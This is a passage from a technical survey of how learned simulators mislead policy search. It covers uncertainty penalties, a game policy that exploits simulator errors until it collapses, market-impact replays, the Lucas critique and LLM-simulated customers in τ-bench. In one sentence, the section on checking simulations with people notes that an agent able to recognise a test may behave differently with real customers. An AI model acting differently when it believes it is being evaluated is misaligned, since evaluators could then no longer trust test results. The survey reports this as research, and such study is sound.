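Penalties are especially useful when an agent has to learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't collect new data to correct the world model. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained four world models on the same recordings, each from a different random starting point. The four should make similar predictions for situations with plenty of similar examples in the recordings, but their predictions may differ widely for other situations. If any two predictions differed by more than a threshold, the simulator ended the run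 in a state with a very low reward, so the search had little to gain from unfamiliar situations.

In theory, this makes the simulated value an approximate lower limit on the real one, so a strategy may look worse than it is but not much better. The guarantee depends on identifying every situation in which the world model could be badly wrong. Checking where four models disagree can miss some of these situations, since all four may make the same mistake about something missing from the recordings.

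Without the penalty, the policies at first did about as well as those from several earlier methods, but on three of the four tasks their real performance fell quickly after a few hundred updates. With the penalty, real performance rose steadily and the simulated value never exceeded it by much. Kidambi and colleagues never used the real results for training, so a learner without the penalty would have had no signal for when to stop.

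The drawback is that the search avoids good strategies that the recordings don't cover. On the four-legged task, policies reached a value of about 3,700 with recordings of a partly trained policy, but only about 1,000 with recordings of random movement.

*MOPO* (2020) uses a gentler version, which keeps the run going and reduces the reward:

adjusted reward = r − λu

Here r is the predicted reward, u is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the paper's experiments, policies trained with the penalty, using either of two estimates for u, did much better than policies trained without it. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that increasing λ for a four-legged robot narrowed the gap between returns in the world model and in a physics simulation, but also lowered the task reward in the world model. A small gap doesn't prove that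 a policy is good, because a robot that stands still might have no gap.

Choosing λ is difficult because the uncertainty estimate may have the wrong scale. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) used disagreement between several predictors to train policies for real robots from recorded data. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested that system's released code and found that disagreement showed where the predictions were worse, but not by how much. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* reports that 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, whereas a well-calibrated estimate would give 68%.

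A badly scaled penalty can itself distort the search. In one of the audit's simulators, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each run as soon as possible. Runs shrank from 228 steps to one. Mistakes in training that simulator partly caused this.

### Accurate predictions and useless policies

The audit suggests that picking the learned simulator with the smallest prediction error can fail badly. It compared a published simulator with the three rebuilt ones from the last section, whose policies fell every time in a physics engine. Those three policies had simulated returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79. The policy from the published simulator had a return of only 2.07 in its own simulator but fell in just 10% of the physics episodes. The failed policies moved into states 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of a policy known to walk. For the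 successful policy, the figure was 1.9 times.

In a second experiment, the researcher trained 18 copies of the published simulator a little further on data from the physics engine used for the test. All 18 became better at predicting that engine one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 no longer produced policies that could walk. The three copies with the smallest one-step error were among those 13. Prediction error on the recorded movements was a poor guide to the simulator's accuracy on the unfamiliar movements that a policy tries while learning.

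A better check was to take a policy already known to walk, run it in each simulator, and measure how well it followed its speed commands. This ranked the simulators in roughly the same order as their own policies' later performance in the physics engine, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. A team that already has a working strategy in use could run the same test. However, all the simulators were derived from the published one, in which the trusted policy walked well, so the test may only have measured how far each copy had drifted from the original. The experiments also covered only one type of robot and used no hardware.

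### Ten heroes in a learned game

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, tracked a policy's results in real games during a long search in a learned simulator. The setting is a computer game in which two teams of five heroes fight over three lanes, defensive towers and each other's base. One policy controlled all five heroes on one team, and its opponent was a trained policy distributed with the game. The "real" games were played in the original software, so the experiment tests transfer from a learned copy of a program to the program itself, not to the physical world.

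The first version of the simulator learned from 2,000 recorded games played by the supplied opponent, scripted players and random ones. A few hand-written rules handled details such as when new units appear. The policy then trained in simulated episodes of 1,400 time steps, far longer than most methods use. Kieto changed the training in stages and played 300 real games with one policy from each stage, except the last, whose policy played 600. The table shows the policies' results when playing as "radiant", one of the two sides.

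| Training, with each change added to those above | Real games won |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Short simulated episodes with the game's own rewards | 0.0% |
| Long episodes and a reward for winning | 1.3% |
| More computers | 5.7% |
| Half the reward for experience points, and new rewards such as for attacking towers | 33.7% |
| Continuous retraining of the simulator on the policy's own games | 53.0% |
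| No penalty for dying, and a tie to the best version proven in real games | 70.2% |

Heroes collect experience points as they play, and the simulator awarded too many. Halving the points' value reduced the incentive to exploit that error. The stages also differed in length and random seeds, so the steps in the table only roughly measure what each change contributed.

#### The collapse

After the policy reached 33.7%, Kieto began retraining the simulator continuously. A quarter of each batch of training data came from the policy's 100 most recent real games, and an improved simulator replaced the old one about every seven minutes. An evaluator played 60 real games per side with each new version of the policy.

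Retraining alone did not make the search stable. In two runs, the policy climbed to about 30 wins in 60 games as radiant, then dropped to between zero and eight within four to six updates. This happened repeatedly, and Kieto had to reset the runs nine times. Lowering the learning rate made each update smaller but didn't delay the collapse.

No measurement inside the simulator gave a useful warning. As the slower run collapsed, these measurements correlated only weakly with real wins: 0.23 for simulated reward, 0.29 for experience points, 0.16 for deaths, −0.10 for towers and −0.37 for the randomness of the policy's choices. Kills and deaths in real games correlated with real wins at 0.84 and 0.82. Kills, deaths and wins all fell together because the policy was learning to stop fighting. In the simulator, avoiding fights looked good because the heroes escaped the penalty for dying and still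 collected too many experience points.

These correlations describe a single collapse, and some measurement Kieto didn't try might have revealed it within the simulation. Still, anyone watching only the simulated reward would have believed the policy was improving steadily.

#### The anchor and the three seed sets

Kieto's remedy was to add a penalty to the training score when the policy's action probabilities differed from those of an anchor, the version with the best record in real games. This let the policy improve on the anchor while staying close to it. In separate tests from the same starting policy, each with one random seed, the anchor penalty prevented the collapse, while removing the penalty for deaths only delayed it by about ten updates. With both changes, the main run never needed a reset.

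A candidate had to pass a validation gate to become the new anchor, and the number of real games played made it important to keep the evidence for choosing a policy apart from the evidence for reporting its quality. Kieto used three kinds of random seeds:

- A fixed set of 60 games per side tested each version after every update. It showed when the policy was collapsing and suggested candidates.
- A gate set of 300 games per side tested each candidate. A candidate replaced the anchor if it won at least nine more games as radiant.
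- Two holdout sets of 300 games per side produced the published win rates and played no part in choosing a policy.

The scores that helped choose a policy were too high, as one would expect of the best of many noisy results. Before the continuous retraining, the policy that looked best on the 60 games won 45% of them but only 34% of the holdout games. With 60 games, the standard error is about six percentage points, so picking the highest of many such scores could easily explain the difference. The final anchor was chosen with a larger test and from fewer candidates, which left less room for luck, and it won 74% of the gate games and 70% of the holdout games.

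A threshold of nine games out of 300 is lenient, at about one standard error of a single result. If a candidate and the anchor were equally good and their results independent, the candidate would still pass roughly one time in five. The gate could therefore promote a candidate that was no better than the anchor, but the four anchor changes in the run brought a real improvement overall, from 53% to 70% of the holdout games.

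Even the holdout result involves a little selection, because the final anchor was the best of the 13 policies Kieto tested on holdout games. The anchor won 213 of 300 games in the first set and 208 of 300 in the second, so luck in the first set can't explain much of the result. The combined win rate is 70.2%, with a 95% interval from 66.4% to 73.7%.

#### What the retraining repaired

Kieto played 100 further games with the final policy and used them to compare simulators that had not trained on those games. The original simulator predicted the right number of fallen towers in its own training data, but 1.79 times the true number in the policy's games, an error in the policy's favour. Its predictions of the heroes' and towers' health 200 steps ahead were worse than assuming that nothing would change. The retrained simulator predicted 1.16 times the true number of fallen towers and reduced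 the average error in the heroes' positions from 22.8 to 9.7 squares.

To measure the effect of this repair, Kieto froze the original and retrained simulators and trained the same starting policy in each, twice with different seeds. Policies trained in the original simulator won 49.0% of their real games, and those trained in the retrained one won 58.2%, a difference of 9.2 points (95% interval 3.5 to 14.7). The rest of the rise to 70.2% came from some mixture of the anchor, further retraining, more computers and more updates, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

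*Rollback* (2026) also adapted a world model to a policy's own real episodes. In eight failed attempts to extract a block, the original model's prediction error grew by a factor of 1.90 from the first quarter of the attempt to the last, compared with 1.38 for the adapted model. But the adapted model had trained on those same episodes, so this is an in-sample comparison. Kieto's evidence for retraining is stronger because it comes from fresh games.

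Some of the simulator's faults remained after the retraining and seem to have shaped how the policy played. The simulator produced only 17% as many stuns as the real game, and its heroes died less than half as often as they should have. In real games the policy rarely used a stun before a kill and lost 3.3 heroes for each one it killed. It was better at destroying towers, which the simulator represented fairly well. It took about ten per game, while the supplied opponent took six. Kieto infers that the policy learned only the parts of the game that its simulator represented. However, an earlier policy played much the same way, and nobody has tested whether simulating stuns properly would change how the policy plays.

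#### The limits of the result

Kieto's policy won none of its 600 holdout games on the other side, called "dire". The supplied opponent also lost every game it played on that side against itself, so the game is heavily unbalanced and losing as dire is little evidence of a weak policy. But the policy lost after about 1,290 time steps on average, compared with 1,090 for an untrained policy and 2,270 for the supplied opponent. The policy's 70% win rate as radiant is a large improvement but not superior play, because the supplied opponent won all 300 games on that side against itself, in less than half as many steps as the policy took.

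The method also used about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions of the policy. These games ran in software, and the cloud computing directly attributed to the whole project cost only $382. A team with a walking robot or a live shop could not run nearly that many trials. Kieto suggests that counting kills and deaths in a few games per update could replace most of the full evaluations. Those counts would have detected this collapse, in which the policy stopped fighting, but a policy that failed in some other way might lose while its counts stayed normal.

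## When people and rivals react differently from the simulation

A simulator can reproduce the past perfectly and still make a new strategy look better or worse than it is, because the people in its records were responding to an old one. Suppose a developer tests a self-driving car in a replay of recorded traffic. When the traffic was recorded, the car stayed in its lane while a driver in the next lane kept to a steady 100 km/h. Under the new strategy, the car pulls out in front of that driver. He doesn't brake in the replay, because he had no reason to brake in the recording. If the gap is small, he hits the car, and the test shows a crash that a real driver would probably have avoided. If the gap is a little larger, the cars come close without touching, and the test shows a smooth lane change, although a real driver would have braked hard and perhaps made the cars behind him brake too.

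### A trade that moves the price

A large purchase uses up the cheapest shares on offer, so the buyer pays more for the rest. Other traders then respond to the higher price. The simplest backtests ignore both effects and fill every order at the recorded price. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, used a more careful method, which replays the recorded orders through a simulated exchange. They inserted an order for twice the number of shares on offer at the best price. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path, because the recorded orders kept arriving unchanged.

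Balch and colleagues also built an artificial market of 100 simulated traders, who placed orders based on rough estimates of the stock's value. They ran each trial twice with the same random seed, once with a large order and once without, so any difference came from the order. This time the price settled at a new level. After the large order, the traders held different numbers of shares and faced different prices, so they placed different orders. Balch and colleagues could not establish which method was more realistic, since nobody can observe how a real market would have moved without the order.

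Researchers do know roughly how far large orders move prices on average. According to the square-root law,

I = Y · σ · √(Q/V)

The square-root law of price impact is I = Yσ√(Q/V), where I is the price change, Q is the size of the order, V is the day's total trading volume, σ is the stock's daily volatility and Y is a constant of about 0.5. For a stock with a daily volatility of 2%, buying 1% of the day's volume raises the price by about 0.1%, and buying 4% raises it by about 0.2%. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) reports that the exponent stays close to one half across Tokyo stocks that differ in other ways. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) lists earlier estimates of the exponent of 0.5 for London and 0.7 for Spain.

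A backtest that charges extra for large orders, as Gencay's does, can use such a formula. Without that charge, a replay is reasonable only for a strategy that trades little. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) uses a replay in which the market doesn't react to the strategy's orders. It describes this as a mild problem when the strategy accounts for 4.5% of trading volume, but a strained assumption at 6.9%.

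Market simulators learned from data can react to an order, but not necessarily correctly. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five neural networks that generate a stream of orders and cancellations one message at a time in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*. They split a large order into 100 small ones and fed these into the stream. They then repeated each run with the orders hidden from the network but still filled by the simulated exchange, to separate the network's reaction from the mechanical effect of using up shares.

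Prices responded in all 25 combinations of network and stock, although nobody had trained the networks to produce this effect. But the exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, so doubling an order would raise its impact by 55% to 131%, compared with 41% under the square-root law. In real markets, the impact falls to about half its peak if the buyer then waits ten times as long as the purchase took. Nigmatulin and colleagues found no such decline in the simulated markets, perhaps because the networks take in only a short stretch of past messages. A strategy trained in such a market could not learn that pausing between purchases lets the price fall back.

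### The Lucas critique

Economists faced the same problem when they used models fitted to past data to compare government policies. In 1976, Robert Lucas set out the general argument, now known as the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. A fitted model describes what people did under past policies. Because people's decisions depend on what they expect, a new policy that changes their expectations also changes their decisions, and the relationships in the model no longer hold. A model can therefore forecast the next few months well and still wrongly predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas credited much of the idea to earlier economists, including Frank Knight and John Muth.

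One of his examples is a tax credit for companies that buy machines. Suppose a machine costs $100, loses 15% of its value each year, and is financed at 14%. The table shows what a company pays to own the machine for one year, leaving out other taxes.

| Policy | Price plus financing | Value after a year | Cost for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | $114.00 | $85.00 | $29.00 |
| Permanent 10% credit | $102.60 | $76.50 | $26.10 |
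| 10% credit for this year only | $102.60 | $85.00 | $17.60 |

With a permanent credit, the used machine is worth less because next year's buyers can get a new one for $90. A temporary credit avoids this loss, so it saves the company $11.40 instead of $2.90 and gives it a strong reason to buy now. A forecast that treats every credit as permanent would badly underestimate the response. For a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as such a forecast would predict. The ratio is higher than in the table because companies also hold back purchases while they wait for the credit to return. He thought realistic delays in investment would probably lower the ratio somewhat.

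Lucas thought an economist could work out how people will respond to a new rule if they understand it and the economist knows their aims. He saw little hope of forecasting responses to improvised or unannounced policies. This is a reason to simulate how people decide rather than replay what they did. The artificial stock market does this in a simple way, but its traders follow fixed rules. They react to a higher price but would never learn to buy on Monday ahead of a large buyer who arrives every Tuesday.

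### Improvement Fidelity

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, study agents that repeatedly revise their own strategies and use a cheap test to decide which revisions to keep. They define Improvement Fidelity as the extent to which changes that look better in the cheap test are still better in the world they create. For an incumbent π and a candidate π′, they compare two differences:

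Δ(test) = V(π′) − V(π)

Δ(real) = J(π′, M[π′]) − J(π, M[π])

V is a strategy's score in the test before deployment, and J is its true score. M[π] is the world as it behaves when strategy π is in use, so the second line evaluates each strategy in its own world. A replay instead evaluates the candidate in the incumbent's world, M[π]. Suppose the shop's current discount rule earns $500 a day. A new rule would earn $560 if customers kept their habits, but only $480 once they learn to wait for the discount. A replay would show a gain of $60 a day, but switching to the new rule would eventually reduce earnings by $20 a day.

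A test can be accurate for nearly all strategies and still be wrong about every change an agent proposes. For example, a test might score 100 strategies whose true scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. It scores 98 of them correctly but swaps the scores of two neighbours, the 60th and 61st from the bottom. It puts 4,949 of the 4,950 pairs in the right order, and its average error is only 0.0002. But if the agent's only proposal is to replace the 61st strategy with the 60th, that change will pass the test every time, even though the 60th is worse.

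The example is artificial, and each mistake reduces the gain by only about 0.01. Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing by the cheap test reduces the gain by at most twice the test's largest error in estimating the candidates' gains. If the best candidate leads the others by more than twice that error, the test will find it. Both guarantees depend on the largest error among the candidates. Reactions make a large error more likely for these candidates because nobody has yet recorded how people respond to them. This adds to the ranking errors that a search can exploit even when nobody reacts.

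### Spending a few expensive tests

A more realistic test, such as a simulation in which the other drivers respond, may take too many resources to run on every candidate. PIVOT-KG, a method from the same paper, selects which candidates to test this way. Suppose a simpler test estimates gains of 5, 4 and −6 for three candidates and is typically off by about 2. Running the realistic test on either of the first two could easily change the choice, but running it on the third would almost certainly be a waste, because no plausible result would make that candidate the winner.

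The method first uses earlier cases that had both a full test and a smaller one needing fewer resources. From these, it estimates how far off the smaller test tends to be and whether its errors for different candidates are correlated. For each candidate, it then estimates how much a full test would reduce the expected loss from choosing wrongly, and divides this by the resources the test would use. It runs the test with the highest ratio, updates its estimates for all the candidates, and repeats until the resources set aside for testing run out. Finally, it picks the candidate with the highest expected gain, or keeps the incumbent if no candidate is expected to be better. Each full test runs the incumbent and the candidate from the same starting point with the same chance events, so that luck affecting both largely cancels out.

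Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of test in 90 cases, 30 each from Leduc and Kuhn, which are simplified poker games, and Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent games. In 51 of the 90 cases, no option came out best in both tests. Several options tied for best in 28 of the 90.

In a separate experiment on Leduc poker, results depended heavily on how long opponents had to adapt. Of the changes that scored as improvements on the quick test, 2.5% made the agent worse when its opponents adapted for one step. When they adapted for eight steps, 51.7% did, so passing the test was no better than chance at identifying a real improvement.

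PIVOT-KG's results were uneven. The table compares its average loss from not choosing the best option with that of a method that picks candidates for full tests at random. The units differ between rows. HighwayEnv is a driving simulator in which other cars react.

| Setting | Full tests allowed | Loss, random choice of tests | Loss, PIVOT-KG | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 2 | 0.046 | 0.009 | 0.036 (0.014 to 0.064) |
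| Kuhn poker | 2 | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.002 (0.000 to 0.006) |
| Melting Pot | 2 | 1.742 | 0.836 | 0.906 (−0.784 to 3.401) |
| HighwayEnv, eight candidates | 4 | 0.0435 | 0.0055 | 0.0380 (0.0300 to 0.0474) |

The gain was clear in Leduc, tiny in Kuhn and unresolved in Melting Pot. In another Melting Pot condition, with less adaptation and five full tests, PIVOT-KG did worse than random testing. The good HighwayEnv result came after two earlier versions of the experiment had been inconclusive at their main budgets, and results in a second driving simulator, MetaDrive, were also inconclusive. Some of the HighwayEnv gain may come from PIVOT-KG's learned corrections to the quick scores, which would help regardless of which candidates it tested.

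In 97% of the 90 cases, PIVOT-KG tested at least one of the two candidates that mattered most to the decision, so poor targeting does not explain the weak results in the games. But testing these candidates helps little if the results are too noisy to show which one is better. Running more full tests per candidate would reduce the noise, but also the savings that make the method attractive.

All these experiments, including the full tests, took place in simulation. They show that reactions can turn an apparent improvement into a loss, but not how often the reactions of real drivers or opponents would do so.

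### Language models that play customers

Developers of customer-service agents can't test a new agent on old transcripts, because a transcript has no answer to a question that the earlier agent never asked. They often have a second language model play the customer instead. In τ-bench, a benchmark set at an airline and a shop, this model is told what to request, such as the return of an air purifier, and the agent has to carry out the request under the company's rules. A program then checks whether the agent made the right changes to the database.

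An agent's score can depend substantially on which model plays the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and varied the simulated customer on 115 shop tasks. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied by a few points, so chance may explain part of the gap. Sonnet 4.5 may also have seen the benchmark's tasks in its training data.

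#### Where simulated customers make tasks easier

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people in the United States on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, and reached 77.8% with one of them.

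The customers simulated by GPT-4o were more helpful than real ones. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of theirs. When the agent asked for a name, postcode and order number, one participant typed only a name and postcode. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The participant needed eight turns to finish the task and GPT-4o needed three. People were also blunter when the agent made a mistake, while simulated customers tended to apologise or suggest something else.

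An agent developed against simulated customers who volunteer everything may never learn to deal with missing information. If a search tries a version that asks fewer questions, that version could score well in simulation and then fail with people who leave details out.

The causes of failure differed as well. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people. People more often misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and might neglect its ability to recover from customers' mistakes.

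#### Where they make tasks harder

Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse than it is. Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, which they had set by running each task five times with a simulated customer. On the tasks where all five runs failed, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of its conversations with Americans.

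Part of that difference is probably due to selection. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks would have succeeded in further simulated runs too. Selection is a harder explanation to apply to the opposite error on moderately difficult tasks. Tasks that succeeded in 60% of simulated runs succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans, but selection should have pushed their rate slightly up, towards the average of about 68% for all shop tasks. There were only three tasks at each level, though, so one unusual task could affect the result considerably.

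In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent also did worse with four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions. At least one model sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A simulator's overall success rate can therefore match the human rate only because excessive helpfulness on some tasks offsets confusion on others.

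#### Which people the simulation represents

Simulated customers imitate some groups of people better than others. Among Americans in Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent's success rate with simulated users differed from its rate with real people by an average of 11.7 percentage points across difficulty levels for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant, though the simulation matched young Indian participants as poorly as young Black Americans.

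Changing the simulated customer's instructions has given mixed results. When Seshadri and colleagues told it to be less polite, its success rates moved closer to those of the Black American, Indian and Kenyan participants and further from those of the white American and Nigerian participants. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, it became less polite, as intended, but its success rates matched people's less well.

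#### Checking the simulation with people

Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that agreement among graders does not solve the problem, because they may all be judging the same unrealistic conversation. The automatic score also needs checking. Zhou and colleagues' participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, although a customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong record. An agent that can recognise a test may also behave differently than it would with real customers.

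Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers to compare many agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. But a paid participant who pretends to return an air purifier has no money at stake and may be more patient than a customer who wants a refund. Only a trial with real customers before full release can show how they react.

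## Finding strategies that tolerate simulator error

A search produces fewer false winners if strategies can't score well by relying on details the simulator may have wrong. One way to prevent this is to vary the doubtful details, so that a strategy has to work under many versions of them. A baker who doesn't know how much a discount raises sales could test each rule with increases from 20% to 150%, instead of assuming that sales double. Robotics researchers have developed this idea since the 1990s.

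### Noise that a controller can't exploit

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much random error (noise) a simulator should add to a robot's sensors and motors. They evolved controllers for the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, to avoid obstacles or drive towards a lamp. For each task, they ran the evolutionary search five times without noise, five times with the amount measured on the real robot, and five times with twice that amount. They then ran the controllers on the robot and scored, out of 10, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

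| Noise in the simulator | Average mark, avoiding obstacles | Average mark, seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers gave the marks themselves and each average covers only five controllers, so the numbers are rough. The individual failures are clearer evidence. In simulation without noise, one controller learned to circle the room by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. Real turns are never that exact, so the robot drifted off its circuit and hit objects on the side where it couldn't sense them. In simulation with double noise, one light-seeking controller moved forward only when random errors happened to raise the readings of both light sensors at once. The real sensors had less noise, and the robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the lamp.

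A search can therefore also exploit noise that is always present. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) proposed changing the doubtful details from one trial to the next and averaging each controller's score over several trials. He slightly varied the features that the task needs, and varied features with no counterpart in reality so much that a controller had to ignore them to score well every time.

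His test was a T-shaped maze. A Khepera robot passed a light on one side of a corridor and had to turn towards that side at the junction. The simulator contained no junction. When the robot reached the end of one straight corridor, the simulator moved it to the middle of another, with a solid wall behind it where the opening should have been. To stop controllers from relying on this false wall, Jakobi made the sensor readings from it high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. He also varied the corridor's width, the robot's starting direction, the drift of its wheels and the range of its sensors.

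The search took about four hours on a workstation, compared with 17 months for the same number of trials on a robot. Jakobi then tested one evolved controller in 60 real trials, 20 in each of three corridor widths, and it succeeded every time. One corridor was 11 cm wide, narrower than any in training.

Jakobi hypothesized that controllers that score reliably in such a simulator will also work in reality, however inaccurate the simulator is. But the designer has to know which details are unreliable, and Jakobi warned that with too much variation no reliable controller will evolve. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) object in *Crossing the Reality Gap* that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing what to vary and how, which they say is especially hard to decide for walking robots.

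### Learning where the simulator is right

Mouret and colleagues used a search that learns which controllers the simulator predicts well. They tested it on a four-legged robot with eight motors, whose movements depended on two numbers, and scored each controller by the distance the robot covered in ten seconds. They first ran ten searches in simulation alone. The best controllers covered an average of 1,294 mm in the simulator but 411 mm on the robot. The distances on the robot had a standard deviation of 425 mm, so some controllers transferred much better than others.

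Each controller had only two parameters, so the team could map the whole range with 5,500 tests on the robot and 5,500 in the simulator. The simulator had four main regions of high scores, while the robot seemed to have one, which partly overlapped one of the simulator's four. Many controllers in the overlap covered more than 900 mm in both settings, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. A search based only on simulated distance would not favor these controllers over those that scored equally well in simulation but failed on the robot.

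The transferability approach looks for such controllers with about ten tests on the robot:

1. Run a few controllers on the robot and in the simulator. For each one, measure the mismatch between the two paths.
2. Describe every controller by its simulated behaviour: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading.
3. Predict the mismatch for untested controllers from the tested ones, giving more weight to those with similar behaviour.
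4. Evolve a population of 40 controllers towards two goals at once, a long simulated distance and a low predicted mismatch.
5. Every 20 generations, test the controller that differs most from the others on the robot, and update the predictions.
6. After 200 generations, pick the controller with the longest simulated distance among those whose predicted mismatch is below a chosen limit.

Suppose two tested gaits had mismatches of 10 and 40, and a new gait differs twice as much from the second as from the first. If the weights are inversely proportional to the square of the difference, they are 1 and ¼, and the new gait's predicted mismatch is (10 + ¼ × 40) / 1¼ = 16.

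Predicting the real distance directly would be harder, because a program would have to learn the physics of walking from ten tests. A simple rule may be enough to recognise a badly simulated gait. For example, simulated robots often bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, so a high position of the robot's centre is a sign that the gait may be badly simulated.

In at least ten runs per method, the controllers found this way walked about as far on the robot as in the simulator, and farther on the robot than those from any other method compared. One of the other methods evolved controllers directly on the robot with 20 tests, and another took the controller that performed best in the simulator and tuned it on the robot in ten steps.

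The best possible gaits covered about 1,500 mm in each setting, and the approach found neither. It steers the search away from any gait the simulator gets wrong, including gaits that would work well in reality. Ten tests were enough partly because the controller had two parameters and many good solutions. A neural network with thousands of parameters could need far more tests.

### Domain randomisation

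Domain randomisation brings Jakobi's idea to modern reinforcement learning. Before each simulated run, the program draws new values for settings such as friction, mass and motor delay. For a robot with a camera, it may also change colours, lighting and the camera's position. The aim is to find the policy with the highest average score over all these versions of the simulator:

J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)]

Here θ stands for the numbers that define the policy and ξ for the simulator's settings. J(θ, ξ) is the policy's expected score with those settings, and E is the average over the chosen ranges. Seo and colleagues trained their humanoid policies this way.

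In their review of randomised simulations, Muratore and colleagues advise starting with the few settings that matter most. A pendulum's length is crucial for balancing it, but the mass of an idealised rolling ball has no effect. Most methods draw new values only at the start of a run, because changing them mid-run can create unrealistic physics. If the cubes in a stack changed size halfway through, for example, they would overlap or lose contact, making the stack move for no physical reason.

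The random versions don't always have to look realistic. Object detectors became more robust when trained on colour patterns that no real object has. However, the review found no evidence that impossible physical values, such as a negative mass, are useful.

### The simulation optimisation bias

Training can use only a limited number of simulator versions, so a policy may fit the particular ones it happened to get. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting error the simulation optimisation bias. It is the same effect as selection among noisy trials, with sampled simulators in place of sampled years. For n sampled simulators, a policy's average score is

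Ĵₙ(θ) = [J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)] / n

and the bias is

b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ)

Each "max" picks the best policy. The first term is the best score on a sample, averaged over all samples the program could have drawn. The second is the true average score of the policy that is best over the full ranges.

Suppose a robot walks on a floor that is equally likely to be grippy or slippery. Long strides score 10 on a grippy floor and 2 on a slippery one, so their true average is 6. Short strides score 5 on both. The table shows what happens when a search samples two simulators and picks the stride length with the better average across them.

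| Floors in the sample | Chance | Long strides | Short strides | Best score | True average of the policy picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both grippy | 25% | 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| One of each | 50% | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Both slippery | 25% | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | | 6 | 5 | 6.75 | 5.75 |

The best score averages 6.75, but no policy has a true average above 6, so the bias is 0.75. If the search always chose long strides, their sample scores would average 6. But when both floors are slippery, it switches to short strides, and the best score is 5 instead of 2. Switching can only raise the best score, so the bias is never negative. The bias falls as the sample grows, from 1.5 with one simulator to 0.75 with two and 0.5 with three.

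The selected policy's true average is 5.75, so its score is one point too high. The remaining 0.25 comes from sometimes selecting the wrong policy.

### A rule for when to stop training

The optimality gap is the amount by which a candidate policy falls short of the best one:

G(θ) = max J − J(θ)

In the example, short strides have a gap of 1. Nobody can calculate the true gap for a real robot task, because that would require the best policy over every possible simulator. Muratore and colleagues estimate it on a sample of simulators by subtracting the candidate's score from the best policy's. For short strides, this gives 5, 1 or 0 in the three rows of the table, or 1.75 on average. This average exceeds the true gap by 0.75, which is the simulation optimisation bias. The estimate is therefore too high on average, which is useful for a safety check, although a single sample can still underestimate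 the gap.

Their method, SPOTA, trains a candidate policy on a few simulators, five in the first round. It then draws 20 new sets of simulators and trains a reference policy on each set, starting from the candidate. In each new simulator, it runs both policies with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and records how much better the reference does. A reference sometimes does worse, because training doesn't always find the best policy. When that happens, SPOTA looks for a better result among the other references, and records a gap of zero if none beats the candidate.

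To allow for chance, SPOTA resamples the recorded gaps 1,000 times and calculates an upper bound on the average gap with about 95% confidence. If the bound is at or below a threshold fixed in advance, training stops. Otherwise, SPOTA trains a new candidate on more simulators.

Muratore and colleagues tested the method on two balancing machines. One tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Each time step earned at most one point. The thresholds were 50 points for the plate and 60 for the cart, and the final bounds were 46.4 and 55.1.

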